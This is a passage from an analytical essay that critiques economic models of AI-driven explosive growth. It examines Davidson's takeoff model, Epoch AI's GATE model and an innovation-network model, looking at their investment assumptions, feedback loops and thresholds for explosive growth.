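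The formula ties the easiest tasks to the hardest, so a higher estimate for the hardest tasks leads to an earlier wake-up. If a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations but keeps 20% automation at 10^32, the formula stretches the whole distribution. The requirement for 6% automation then falls about tenfold, and wake-up comes roughly 2.5 years earlier. Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks lie close together above the 20% level, they are probably closer together below it too. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but it hardly justifies moving the surge in investment by years.

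The critic rewrote the code to keep the requirements below 20% automation fixed, then tried a case in which full automation needs hardly any more compute than 20% automation. In Davidson's version, wake-up came three years later than in the best-guess case and full automation a little over one year earlier. In the rewritten version, wake-up didn't move and full automation came 3.4 years earlier. The three-year delay in wake-up therefore coincided with a delay of about two years in full automation. Some of the two-year delay must come from AI doing less research in the early years, so the test doesn't isolate spending either, but it suggests that the timing of the investment surge matters more than the later feedback through world output.

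### Profit incentives and other objections

Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out companies' incentives to invest in training runs and research, and relies on "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after wake-up. He estimated the overall growth in investment directly rather than modeling reinvested revenue or outside funding in detail.

This omission could make the forecast dates too early, because AI companies might capture too little of the value they create. Davidson has conceded that they might then be unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion, even after many investors had recognized AI's potential. The dates could also be too late, because the model changes only the growth rate of investment. Davidson worries that this is too conservative for chip research, where spending might jump as soon as people saw the potential.

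Investment in the Full Takeoff Model also never falls back after wake-up. But AI could automate the easy tasks, then stall for lack of good training data and disappoint its investors. Spending would drop, and full automation might come much later even if the compute it required was not especially large. The critic who rewrote the code used a case like this against Davidson's claim that takeoff will last less than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve. The objection is a good one, because a model that rules out a fall in spending isn't much evidence against a long takeoff caused by one.

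A similar problem affects Davidson's claim that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings an earlier date. He reasons that with a wider gap, useful AI arrives earlier and then speeds up everything after it. In his runs, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three. But this comparison holds the other inputs fixed. If takeoff is slow because AI is difficult to fit into existing work, the same difficulty may also limit how much AI can help with research. The critic found that widening the gap, strengthening the bottlenecks in research and removing the option of longer thinking produced a slower takeoff and a later date.

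Other readers doubted that semi-endogenous growth models deserve much trust. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to predict what additional research spending would achieve. Such a model's predictions match a simple trend when research effort grows at its usual pace, and show faster progress when effort grows faster. That is a fair defence of using the model, but it does little to show that the inputs are right. For algorithms, Davidson took the measured rate of progress in image recognition and, following Cotra, halved it on the grounds that researchers would find it harder to improve a kind of AI nobody had yet built.

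The model also assumes that people put AI to work immediately and that displaced workers move at once to the tasks that remain. Davidson recognises that both assumptions speed up the takeoff, but he expects delays to be shorter in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't depend on winning over customers. If he is right, the delays weaken the economic loop more than the research loop. He says the model's growth rates for world output are probably too high because it leaves out these delays.

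### The assumed spending and what happened

Davidson wrote that nobody could spend $100 billion on AI chips at the time because the industry didn't make enough of them. Nvidia's data centre revenue was then about $10 billion a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the US spent more than $200 billion on AI compute in 2025.

That spending had grown at 89% a year since 2023, four times the 22% that Davidson expected after wake-up and more than twice the 40% he said would surprise him. At 22%, it would have reached about $57 billion by 2025, instead of $219 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Davidson, who was estimating growth in the number of chips worldwide and deliberately left out price rises. He also noted that chipmakers can expand the supply of AI chips quickly by making fewer of other kinds. But these differences seem unlikely to explain most of a fourfold error.

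The surge also came well before AI revenue approached the $3 trillion a year that corresponds to the wake-up threshold. OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion. The simplest explanation is that investors acted on what they expected AI to become, though it is also possible that AI could already have readily automated 6% of cognitive tasks by then and businesses were slow to use it. Davidson thought investors were likely to act on expectations, writing that wake-up would probably come long before AI produced tens of trillions of dollars a year, once impressive demonstrations had made its potential clear. A trigger based on AI's current ability can't represent investment driven by expectations very well.

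The other two inputs have also grown faster than expected. In Davidson's model, computing power per dollar at first doubles about every three years, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, a rate that doubles it in less than two years. Algorithmic efficiency in the model doubles every 2.2 years after wake-up, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown roughly threefold a year.

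These errors affect the forecast dates more than the economic loop does. With spending, chips and algorithms following recent trends, the worked forecast crossed the 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years without any feedback, while Davidson's best-guess case took five years with both loops included.

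## Epoch AI's GATE model, in which investors choose how much to spend

Davidson's wake-up rule speeds up AI investment once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, whether or not the extra spending would be profitable. GATE instead has a hypothetical planner who calculates the investment that would make people best off over the coming decades and spends that amount from the first year. In the default run, that is about $25 trillion in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Either investors are spending far too little or something is wrong with the model, and which of these is true affects how far to trust the dates it forecasts.

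### The three modules

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better algorithms. Let *Q* be the computing power of all AI chips, in operations per year, and *H* the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

yearly change in *Q* = (dollars' worth of new chips × *H*) − 0.3*Q*

because 30% of existing chips fail or become obsolete each year. Effective compute is *Q* × *S*, where *S* is algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms improve every chip already running, whereas better chip designs help only once someone buys the new chips.

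*H* and *S* both follow the research equation given earlier, in which growth is proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β, but GATE measures research effort *R* in dollars. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the world richer. This means GATE includes the economic loop but not the research loop. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) notes that algorithms could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%.

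Measuring effort in dollars also lowers the return to research. *GATE* starts from estimated returns to researchers' labour of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. It then cuts the effect of extra spending by about two thirds, because more money doesn't buy proportionately more research. The resulting parameters imply returns of about 1.8 and 0.44 for each unit of growth in spending. Epoch AI's online documentation lists 5.2 and 1.25 as the returns themselves, so it differs from the paper on an important part of the feedback loop.

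The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do, *f*. This share starts at 10% and stays there until the largest training run passes a threshold. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(*E* / *E*₀) / log(*E*₁ / *E*₀)

*E* is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because AI systems can do harder tasks if they run for longer. *E*₀ is the threshold and *E*₁ is the requirement for full automation. The default for *E*₁ is 10^36.5 operations, from Cotra's work, and the other defaults put *E*₀ at about 10^30.6. Each tenfold increase in *E* between *E*₀ and *E*₁ adds 15 percentage points to *f*. Running a system for longer can make up for a training run about 300 times too small, so full automation requires a training run of only 10^34 operations, or 200 million times the starting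 size.

The planner runs "digital workers" on the compute it doesn't use for training. Replacing one person for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The starting stock of chips can perform 10^28 operations a year, enough to do the work of ten trillion people on the easiest task or 10,000 on the hardest.

The economic module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital *K*, such as buildings and machines, to produce world output:

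*Y* = *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

*T* is total labour, added up across tasks in a way that makes scarce tasks hold back the rest:

*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Here *T*ᵢ is the amount of work on task *i*, and a negative ρ creates bottlenecks like those in Davidson's model. If unlimited digital workers did half of all tasks and people moved to the other half, *T* would rise 5.8-fold and, with capital unchanged, output would rise about 3.1-fold. Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks is only slightly less restrictive.

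Part of the output then goes back to the first module as investment. Once AI can do every task, doubling both computing power and ordinary capital doubles output, so the economic loop has a strength of one even if research stops. Research raises growth until hardware and software reach their limits.

### Adjustment costs and technical limits

If the planner could buy any quantity of chips at today's price, the loop would run much faster. GATE prevents this with an adjustment cost, which makes chips more expensive the faster the stock expands. Let *u* be the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock. With the default settings, the average cost of a chip relative to its normal price is

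((1 + 2*u*)^4 − 1) / (8*u*)

| Chips bought in a year, relative to existing stock | Average cost relative to normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 500% | 366 |

The 2 in the formula is a timescale of two years, which *GATE* takes from a study of 635 chip factories. Construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 has weaker support. Economists usually assume 2 for ordinary capital, but Epoch AI chose 4 because the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand.

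Research also becomes less productive as technology approaches its limits. GATE caps *H* at 100,000 times its starting value, a ceiling Epoch AI derived from the maximum energy efficiency of current chip technology, electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and a ten-year life for each chip. The ceiling is five powers of ten above the starting value, and GATE multiplies the growth rate of *H* by the fraction of those five that remains. After a tenfold improvement, the same research produces 80% of the growth it otherwise would, and after a thousandfold improvement 40%.

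Algorithms have a lower ceiling, at 10,000 times their starting efficiency, so a hundredfold improvement already halves the growth that research produces. Epoch AI calls this ceiling highly speculative and considers a very wide range plausible. The model also limits total computing power to account for the heat that chips give off, but this limit is ten billion times the starting stock and hardly matters before full automation.

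### How the planner divides output

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and splits the existing compute between training and running AI. The aim is to maximise

∫ *e*^(−(0.05 − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) d*t*, with η = 1.45

where *c* is consumption per person and *n* is population growth. The 0.05 discounts future wellbeing by 5% a year. The parameter η describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

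The model can't be solved with a formula, so a computer searches for the solution. It starts from a guess, simulates 160 years with five independent choices a year, and adjusts all 800 choices until further changes bring almost no improvement. Because it adjusts all the years together, spending in 2025 depends on what AI will produce in 2035 and later. The planner also knows in advance how much compute every task will take.

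Foresight can discourage investment. In models of this kind, an investment is worth making only if its yearly return exceeds the discount rate plus η times the growth in consumption per person. GATE's planner needs a return of about 8% when consumption is growing at 2%, but 34% when it is growing at 20%, because people who will soon be much richer gain little from saving. The planner still invests a quarter of world output.

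The model is also limited in what it can include because its planner optimises over an unlimited future. It leaves out technological progress outside AI. According to *GATE*, including AI's effect on general research would often send future consumption to infinity, making the maximisation difficult. This omission makes the growth results more conservative.

### The default run

In the launch announcement for *GATE*, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Three months later Potlogea and Ho put the share at 24%, or about $25 trillion. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. The planner moves resources out of ordinary capital and into chip factories and data centres because automating sooner is worth so much.

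In GATE, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%.

Epoch AI's written accounts are less specific about full automation. The announcement says that the world can assemble enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version for their podcast, and *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025) puts full automation in the default run at 2035 or 2040.

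The published settings may explain why growth takes off so early. Running all the starting chips for a year provides about 200 times the compute of the largest training run so far, and automation begins to spread once a run is about 230 times as large as that one. The planner can therefore get most of the way to the threshold in the first year by using all the world's AI chips for a single training run. No company or government could do that in practice, because the chips belong to competing firms with customers to serve.

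Once automation begins, its speed determines growth. If digital workers are plentiful, raising *f* from 10% to 30% increases output by about 51% with capital unchanged. That is 23% a year if spread over two years, but about 4% a year over ten. Potlogea and Ho conclude from their runs that bottlenecks between tasks slow growth less than they had expected. That conclusion holds only if automation moves as fast as it does in GATE, and that speed depends on the planner's enormous investment.

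### Uncertain investors, outside benefits and immobile workers

Epoch AI considers 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and built three optional additions that make the model less aggressive.

The uncertainty option makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner initially sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will reach 100%. Once AI passes 30%, which happens early in the run, the planner becomes certain of full automation. The planner is also always certain how much compute each step will require, although this is among the most uncertain inputs in the model.

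The second addition accounts for companies doing too little research because some of the benefits go to others. GATE models this by dividing research spending by a number when the planner calculates what the research will achieve. Potlogea and Ho set this number at 10.

With the third addition, people whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other work. Raising *f* from 10% to 30% then increases output by about 29% instead of 51%. Over two years, that is growth of 13% a year instead of 23%.

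| Version | AI investment in 2025, share of world output | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% | over 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated |
| Outside benefits only | almost unchanged | not reported |
| Outside benefits and uncertainty | about 15% | not reported |
| All three | not reported | 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated |

With all three additions, growth still exceeds 30% a year around the point of full automation.

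Potlogea and Ho report growth by level of automation, not by year, so their results don't show how many years each change adds. According to Epoch AI's launch thread, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, growth becomes very rapid within two decades even when investors are uncertain. The adjustment-cost formula suggests the delay from lower initial spending is small. If all AI investment went to chips, cutting it from 24% to 15% of output would reduce first-year chip purchases by only about 12%, because the last chips bought are so expensive.

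Benzell and Fradkin found larger effects from the compute requirements. Raising the requirement for full automation to 10^41 operations, the highest value the online version accepts, delayed full automation to the second half of the century. Narrowing the range of compute over which automation happens delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and full automation somewhat. Epoch AI also names these two inputs, along with the returns to hardware and software research, as the most important in the model.

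### Should the world have spent $25 trillion?

Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with announced projects of about $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Stargate spreads its budget over several years, so the yearly gap is more than fiftyfold. GATE's estimate of actual spending on compute at the start of the run is $200 billion a year, 1/125 of what the planner invests.

If all the money went on chips, the formula implies that, with the default starting stock, $25 trillion would buy only about four times as many chips as $200 billion. The chips bought for $25 trillion would cost about $54 billion at normal prices, so nearly all of the money would pay for getting them quickly. The default settings also seem poorly calibrated, because they imply that $200 billion buys only about $13 billion worth of chips at normal prices.

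Potlogea and Ho's case for real underinvestment starts from the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays for labour. If AI could do all that work, bringing full automation forward by even a year would be worth a great deal, though how much depends on the discount rate. An extra $50 trillion ten years from now is worth $23 trillion today at 8% a year, but only $8 trillion at 20% and less than $3 trillion at 34%. The argument is therefore weaker when people expect very rapid growth. GATE's recommended investment is still $25 trillion with this effect included, partly because automation raises output beyond the wages it replaces and partly because the gains begin long before full automation.

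Investors might also hold back because they can't capture enough of the returns. Potlogea and Ho doubt that this fully explains their caution, since dividing research spending by 10 in the planner's calculation hardly changed investment in 2025. But that test is weak, because with λ at 0.14, cutting research spending tenfold reduces its effect on growth by only 28%. The adjustment also applies only to research, while the planner still counts every benefit that flows from chips. A company that buys chips shares those benefits with its customers and loses more of them when competitors cut prices. How much that would reduce investment hasn't been tested in GATE.

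Adding uncertainty to the model cuts initial investment by more than a third, which explains part of the gap. Investment is still 15% of output, or about $16 trillion. Modeling uncertainty more fully might cut it further, because real investors don't know how much compute automation will take or whether their own company will survive to profit from it. Potlogea and Ho also mention possible regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and psychological reasons such as a tendency to assume life will carry on as normal.

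The remaining possibility is that the model overstates what the money would achieve. Its assumptions are stronger evidence of this than disbelief in 23% growth, because that growth follows from an investment nobody made. In GATE, digital workers can replace miners and cleaners without anyone building robots, businesses adopt AI at once, and the planner can combine all the world's chips. Each assumption makes early spending more profitable than it would really be. Epoch AI also explains that the planner's first choices aren't tied to actual spending, so the run can begin with a jump that no real economy could make.

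Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they see the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They add that the harms of faster AI development weigh against spending more. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because the assumptions that favour early investment are the least realistic.

### The published reviews

Epoch AI published reviews of GATE by the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Golub called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publication. He particularly valued its distinction between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. Greenblatt thought GATE did better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for more chip factories, but he disagreed with much of the rest.

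Greenblatt's main objection is that GATE leaves out AI that outperforms people. In the model, a digital worker does what a person does, and more compute only adds more workers or more tasks. Greenblatt argued that much faster and more capable AI could transform research, or build chip factories faster than today's supply chain can. He called the assumptions that exclude these possibilities "fatal". Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation.

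Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that some AI researchers find the model far too conservative and that its treatment of research could be much more aggressive. They argue that criticism from both sides is a reason for moderate confidence. This doesn't answer Greenblatt's criticism, because a model can be both too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about research, and the errors may not cancel out.

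Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE divides compute between training and running AI and sets none aside for experiments, though he believed that companies used more compute for research than for either. The limitations section of *GATE* doesn't discuss this. If algorithmic progress needs experiments, the model understates the resources it requires, because the planner spends dollars on research but no compute.

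Golub focused on the economics. GATE keeps ρ constant, so people and AI complement each other in the same way throughout the run. He expected this relationship to change, for example if AI systems that now assist experienced staff later supervised or replaced them, and thought the change could alter the model's main predictions. The published paper acknowledges that a single constant is too simple and cites the research Golub recommended.

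Golub's other large concern was the planner, whose choices match those of a perfectly competitive economy with complete markets, apart from the outside benefits of research. He wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change the result, and expected they could have large effects on timelines. These effects could go in either direction. Companies racing for a monopoly may spend too much, and research that creates dangers for everyone else may already be excessive. Epoch AI's adjustment for outside benefits covers only the case in which companies do too little research, and the paper leaves competition between companies to later work.

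Benzell and Fradkin also pointed out that GATE's planner trains one model for the whole world, while in reality several leading companies repeat much of the same training. Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five and guessed that this might delay the forecast by only a year. Under GATE's automation formula, making a training run five times smaller lowers the share of tasks AI can do by about 11 percentage points. Both economists put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand.

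A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post objected to the growth figures for a different reason. GATE's tasks all produce a single consumer good, so people can't run out of uses for what AI makes cheaply. In reality, spending tends to shift towards things whose production improves slowly, such as live concerts, and this lowers overall growth. Slower growth would leave less money for chips. The paper lists complementarity between different goods as a possible future addition to the model.

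### Separating the loop from the planner's foresight

Epoch AI's accounts of GATE don't include a run with AI investment fixed on its past trend, which would show how much the feedback from output to spending matters. Comparing the default run with an ordinary trend forecast can't show this, because the planner also raises spending in the first year, before AI has added anything to output.

Benzell had urged Epoch AI a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. He argued that the planner mainly serves to determine that rate, and does so in an unrealistic and confusing way. A fixed saving rate would have made the comparison easier, because a user could hold the share of output going to AI constant and see what growth in output adds.

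GATE's largest training run has to grow 200-million-fold. The growth equation from the worked forecast gives a rough estimate of just under eight years for this if that forecast's trend continues, but spending would by then reach almost $250 trillion a year, more than twice current world output. An alternative assumption is that spending grows 2.5-fold a year from $200 billion until it reaches 24% of output, in about 2030, and then grows only as fast as output.

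Full automation comes in about 2039 if output grows at its usual 3% a year, and in about 2036 if AI raises output growth to 20% a year from 2030. In this example, the feedback from output brings full automation forward by nearly three years. The calculation leaves out adjustment costs, and it uses the price-performance trend and the return to research from the worked forecast instead of GATE's own research equations.

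Separately, the planner's foresight brings $25 trillion of spending forward by about five years compared with the trend, but because of adjustment costs, the extra money buys far fewer chips than it would in 2030.

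## The innovation network model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek

GATE is the more detailed numerical model, but so many processes interact in it that its results don't show how strong the economic loop is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) leaves out most of that detail to derive a one-line condition for explosive growth, with separate terms for the economic loop and the research loop. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it as a working paper. Korinek did the research at the University of Virginia and now heads economic studies of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute.

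### Why growth stays steady without automation

The model starts from the research equation given earlier, in which a technology's growth rate is proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β. For the economy's general technology, β is about 3.1, so doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to about a ninth unless research effort rises to compensate.

Progress in one field of research also speeds up progress in others, and the model represents these links as an innovation network. Better chips let software researchers try more ideas, and better software helps engineers design chips. Suppose a 1% improvement in chips eventually makes software 0.5% better, and a 1% improvement in software makes chips 3% better. A 1% gain in chips then leads to a further gain in chips of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5%, and the gain grows with each pass through the loop. The strong effect of software on chips makes up for the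 weak effect of chips on software. With many fields, the effects form a table of numbers (a matrix), and growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. That eigenvalue is the factor by which growth is multiplied on each pass through the network, once the pattern of growth across fields has stabilized.

Output provides a further link, because a richer economy can buy more equipment for its laboratories. Without automation this link is very weak:

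1. General technology improves by 1%.
2. Output eventually rises by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67%. Labour earns 60% of income, and the extra output also pays for more machines and buildings, which raise output again.
3. Equipment in research rises by the same 1.67%. Capital's share in research is only about 0.1, so research effort rises by 0.167%.
4. To keep technology growing at its old pace from the new, higher level, effort would have had to rise by 3.1%.

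The loop strength is 0.167 / 3.1, or about 0.05. The economic loop alone is far too weak to cause an explosion, which would require capital's share in research to exceed 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86. The actual share is 0.1, and a share can't exceed 1.

### Replacing researchers with machines

Labour, which makes up the other 90% of research, limits the feedback because a richer economy can buy more chips but not more people. If AI does some of the research, part of the labour input starts to grow with the economy.

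AI labour also becomes cheaper as chips and software improve. In the model, the quantity of AI labour is the money invested in chips multiplied by chip quality and software quality. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of output, chip quality and software quality.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues let AI take over a different share of tasks in each of four activities:

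- *f*S is the share in research on AI software.
- *f*H is the share in research on chips.
- *f*A is the share in research on general technology, meaning everything else that makes the economy more productive.
- *f*Y is the share in producing goods and services.

In each activity, human labour has the exponent 1 − *f* and AI labour the exponent *f*, so 1% more AI labour raises the total labour input by *f*%.

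Software research effort rises by *f*S%. The return to research is about 1, so software improves by about *f*S%.

Chip research effort rises by *f*H%. The return here is about 5, an estimate based on the history of Moore's law, so chips improve by 5*f*H%.

General research effort rises by *f*A%, with a return of only 0.32 (the inverse of 3.1). Output then rises by 0.53 (0.32 / 0.6) times *f*A%, once the economy has added the machines and buildings it can now afford.

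In goods production, the extra AI labour raises output by 0.6*f*Y% directly. The same accumulation of capital divides this by 0.6, which leaves *f*Y%.

Better software, better chips and higher output all add to AI labour, so the effects simply add up. Growth is explosive if the original 1% comes back as more than 1%:

*f*S + 5*f*H + 0.53*f*A + *f*Y > 1

Automating a task in chip research therefore counts for five times as much as automating one in software research or goods production, and nearly ten times as much as automating one in general research. In their summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues say a chip research task counts for about ten times as much as a task in producing final goods. This doesn't match the calibrated condition, where the ratio is close to ten only when chip research is compared with general research.

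The condition stays the same when the model accounts for chips wearing out. The paper proves this with a method from a note by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026). Jones credits the argument to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which had found a cleaner proof than he could for a result in one of his earlier papers. Land and other inputs in fixed supply make little difference. If they account for a tenth of production, the level of automation needed everywhere rises only from about 13% to 14%.

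### What the economic loop adds

Two of the paper's corollaries make it possible to isolate the economic loop. The first covers the technologies behind AI and leaves out output, so its condition has only the terms for software and chip research. Spending on chips stays fixed, but each dollar still buys better chips over time. If AI does the same share *f* of tasks in both kinds of research, growth explodes when 6*f* exceeds 1, which happens when *f* is above about 17%. The second corollary covers the whole economy, and with equal automation everywhere, the coefficients add up to 7.53 and the threshold falls to about 13%.

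The economic loop therefore supplies 1.53 of the 7.53, or about a fifth of the total strength. That share depends heavily on the return to chip research, which is high because chips have improved very quickly for half a century. Transistors are now so small that physical limits may soon slow that improvement. The table recalculates both thresholds for lower returns, with everything else unchanged.

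| Return to chip research | Threshold without the economic loop | Threshold with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 0 | 100% | 40% |

The economic loop matters most when the research loop is weak. For example, if chip research stopped producing anything, the research loop alone could cause an explosion only if every software task were automated, while the two loops together would need 40% automation across the economy.

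Forethought's earlier piece *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* drew on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden and reflects a similar view. It puts the odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest odds even though automating a task there counts for much less in the formula than automating one in chip research. The two rankings are compatible because a loop that makes more chips of an existing design doesn't need a steady supply of new ideas.

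Long-run growth rises slowly with automation at first, then very quickly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that 8% automation doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and that level is more than halfway to the threshold for explosive growth. In the model's equations, equal automation of *f* multiplies long-run growth by about (1 − *f*) / (1 − 7.53*f*), which is 1.5 at 5% automation, 2.3 at 8% and 9 at 12%. An economy could therefore get close to the threshold before its measured growth rose much, especially as actual growth takes time to approach its long-run rate.

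The feedback in this model depends on the output of the whole economy, a fixed share of which goes into chips. Recent growth in AI spending has come almost entirely from a rising share of output, since the economy has grown far more slowly. The condition describes what would happen after that share stopped rising, so it can't be used to explain the current boom or predict how long investors will keep funding it.

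### The simulated dates

Crossing the threshold doesn't determine when output would reach infinity, which growth theory calls a singularity. Davidson and colleagues therefore simulate several cases with starting values based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and nothing else puts the economy exactly on the threshold. Adding 5% automation in the other three activities produces a singularity in about six years. Automating 15% of every activity produces one in about 16 years, and automating 20% produces one in about nine. These last two results follow the caption to the paper's figure. The main text swaps them, which must be a slip, because more automation can't delay the singularity in this model.

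The contribution of each loop follows from the condition:

| Automation | Strength of the research loop | Added by the economic loop | Combined strength | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research 100%, other activities 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | none |
| Software research 100%, other activities 5% | 1.25 | 0.08 | 1.33 | 6 |
| 15% everywhere | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.20 | 0.31 | 1.51 | 9 |

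In the six-year case, the one in the paper's abstract, the economic loop hardly matters. The combined strength would still be 1.25 without it, and most of the excess over 1 comes from automating 5% of chip research. At 15% automation everywhere, however, the research loop alone falls short of the threshold, and the economic loop makes up the difference.

The six-year case arrives before the nine-year one although its combined strength is lower. A simplified version of the model suggests why. If a single technology improves only through the work of AI, the time to the singularity is

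1 / (β × (loop strength − 1) × starting growth rate)

With β at 1 and a loop strength of 1.13, a technology that starts out growing at 2% a year takes 385 years to reach a singularity, while one that starts out tripling each year, as AI algorithms recently have, takes seven. Full automation of software research puts most of the feedback into the fastest-growing part of the system, whereas equal automation also spreads it over slower parts. Near the threshold, the wait can last for generations even when initial growth is this fast, with a loop strength of 1.01 giving about 90 years.

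A slower calibration in an appendix to the paper gives later dates. The thresholds are more robust than the dates because they depend only on the returns to research and the shares of tasks. In the simplified formula, halving the starting growth rate doubles the wait but does not change the threshold.

### How much weight the six years can bear

In these simulations, AI takes over all software research at once. The six years start then, so a forecaster has to add the time until that happens. AI continues to do only 5% of other work until the singularity, even though its labour has become almost unlimited. That is hard to believe, and it probably makes the time from then to the singularity too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead lets the share of research tasks that AI can do rise as AI improves.

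The same work contains a sharper objection to models in which progress only makes AI labour more plentiful. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The equations of Davidson and colleagues may therefore overstate what a huge number of mediocre AI researchers would achieve and understate what a few brilliant ones would.

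The calibration also implies unrealistically high investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. US spending on AI compute was less than 1% of US output in 2025. The high rates don't affect the explosion condition, which depends only on growth rates, so an economy that always puts 1% of its output into chips has the same threshold as one that always puts in 25%. The dates are less robust, because a lower investment rate would make the stock of chips grow more slowly at the start.

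The chips in the model only run AI workers, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and research experiments. If training and experiments took a constant fraction of all chips, the growth rates would stay the same. But larger training runs also produce AI that can do more kinds of work, and leaving that out makes the feedback too weak. If experiments limit progress, leaving them out makes software research look easier to speed up than it is. Together, these omissions could make the feedback either too weak or too strong.

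Estimates of the return to software research range from 0.83 to 1.3 and come from chess programs and image recognition. One attempt to measure it for leading AI companies gave 1.2 to 1.8, but the method assumes steady growth, which AI has not had recently. The claim that full software automation is at the threshold for explosive growth depends heavily on this value. At 0.83, software feedback alone fades out, while at 1.8 it is well above the threshold. The threshold for equal automation varies only between 12% and 14%, because chip research contributes most of the sum.

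Returns measured on human researchers may also not apply to AI. When a field doubles its human workforce, the new recruits may be less talented than the existing researchers. Copies of an AI system are all equally good, which would make the return higher than the one measured on humans.

A single date also suggests more certainty than the model supports. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) argues more generally that deterministic equations of this kind don't show how uncertain the date is or how a delay in putting new AI to use affects the singularity.

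The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed to go once round a feedback loop its generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that a quantity can reach infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the literal sense, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but the quantity stays finite however large the gain on each trip round the loop.

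Ord illustrates the shrinking case with a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and since they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take three years and nine months in total. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. This growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

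The economic loop is slow. With the two-year construction lag from the worked forecast, it can run only three times in six years. Software research can go round faster, so the problem is less serious for the case that relies mainly on software. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real quantities to become infinite, and treats the singularity as a sign that something outside the equations must take over first. On that reading, the threshold marks the start of a temporary acceleration, and "six years" means that it could be very large within that time.

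### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The 13% figure depends most on how tasks combine. The basic model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plenty of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another, and AI labour never loses its effect on total output. An elasticity below 1 produces bottlenecks like those in GATE.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and AI does 13% of tasks, with AI and human labour at first spread equally over the tasks they do. An extra 1% of AI labour then raises the total by 0.13%. If AI labour doubles but AI can still do only those tasks, that figure drops to about 0.03%, and the combined loop strength falls from 1 to about 0.2. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening, because the growth of AI labour itself weakens the loop.

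They answer that AI may keep taking over new tasks. According to the paper's abstract, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, and a calculation with the same simple setup gives an idea of the speed required. To keep the effect of AI labour constant, the ratio of automated to human tasks, *b* / (1 − *b*), must grow at (1 − *σ*) times the growth rate of the ratio of AI to human labour, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution.

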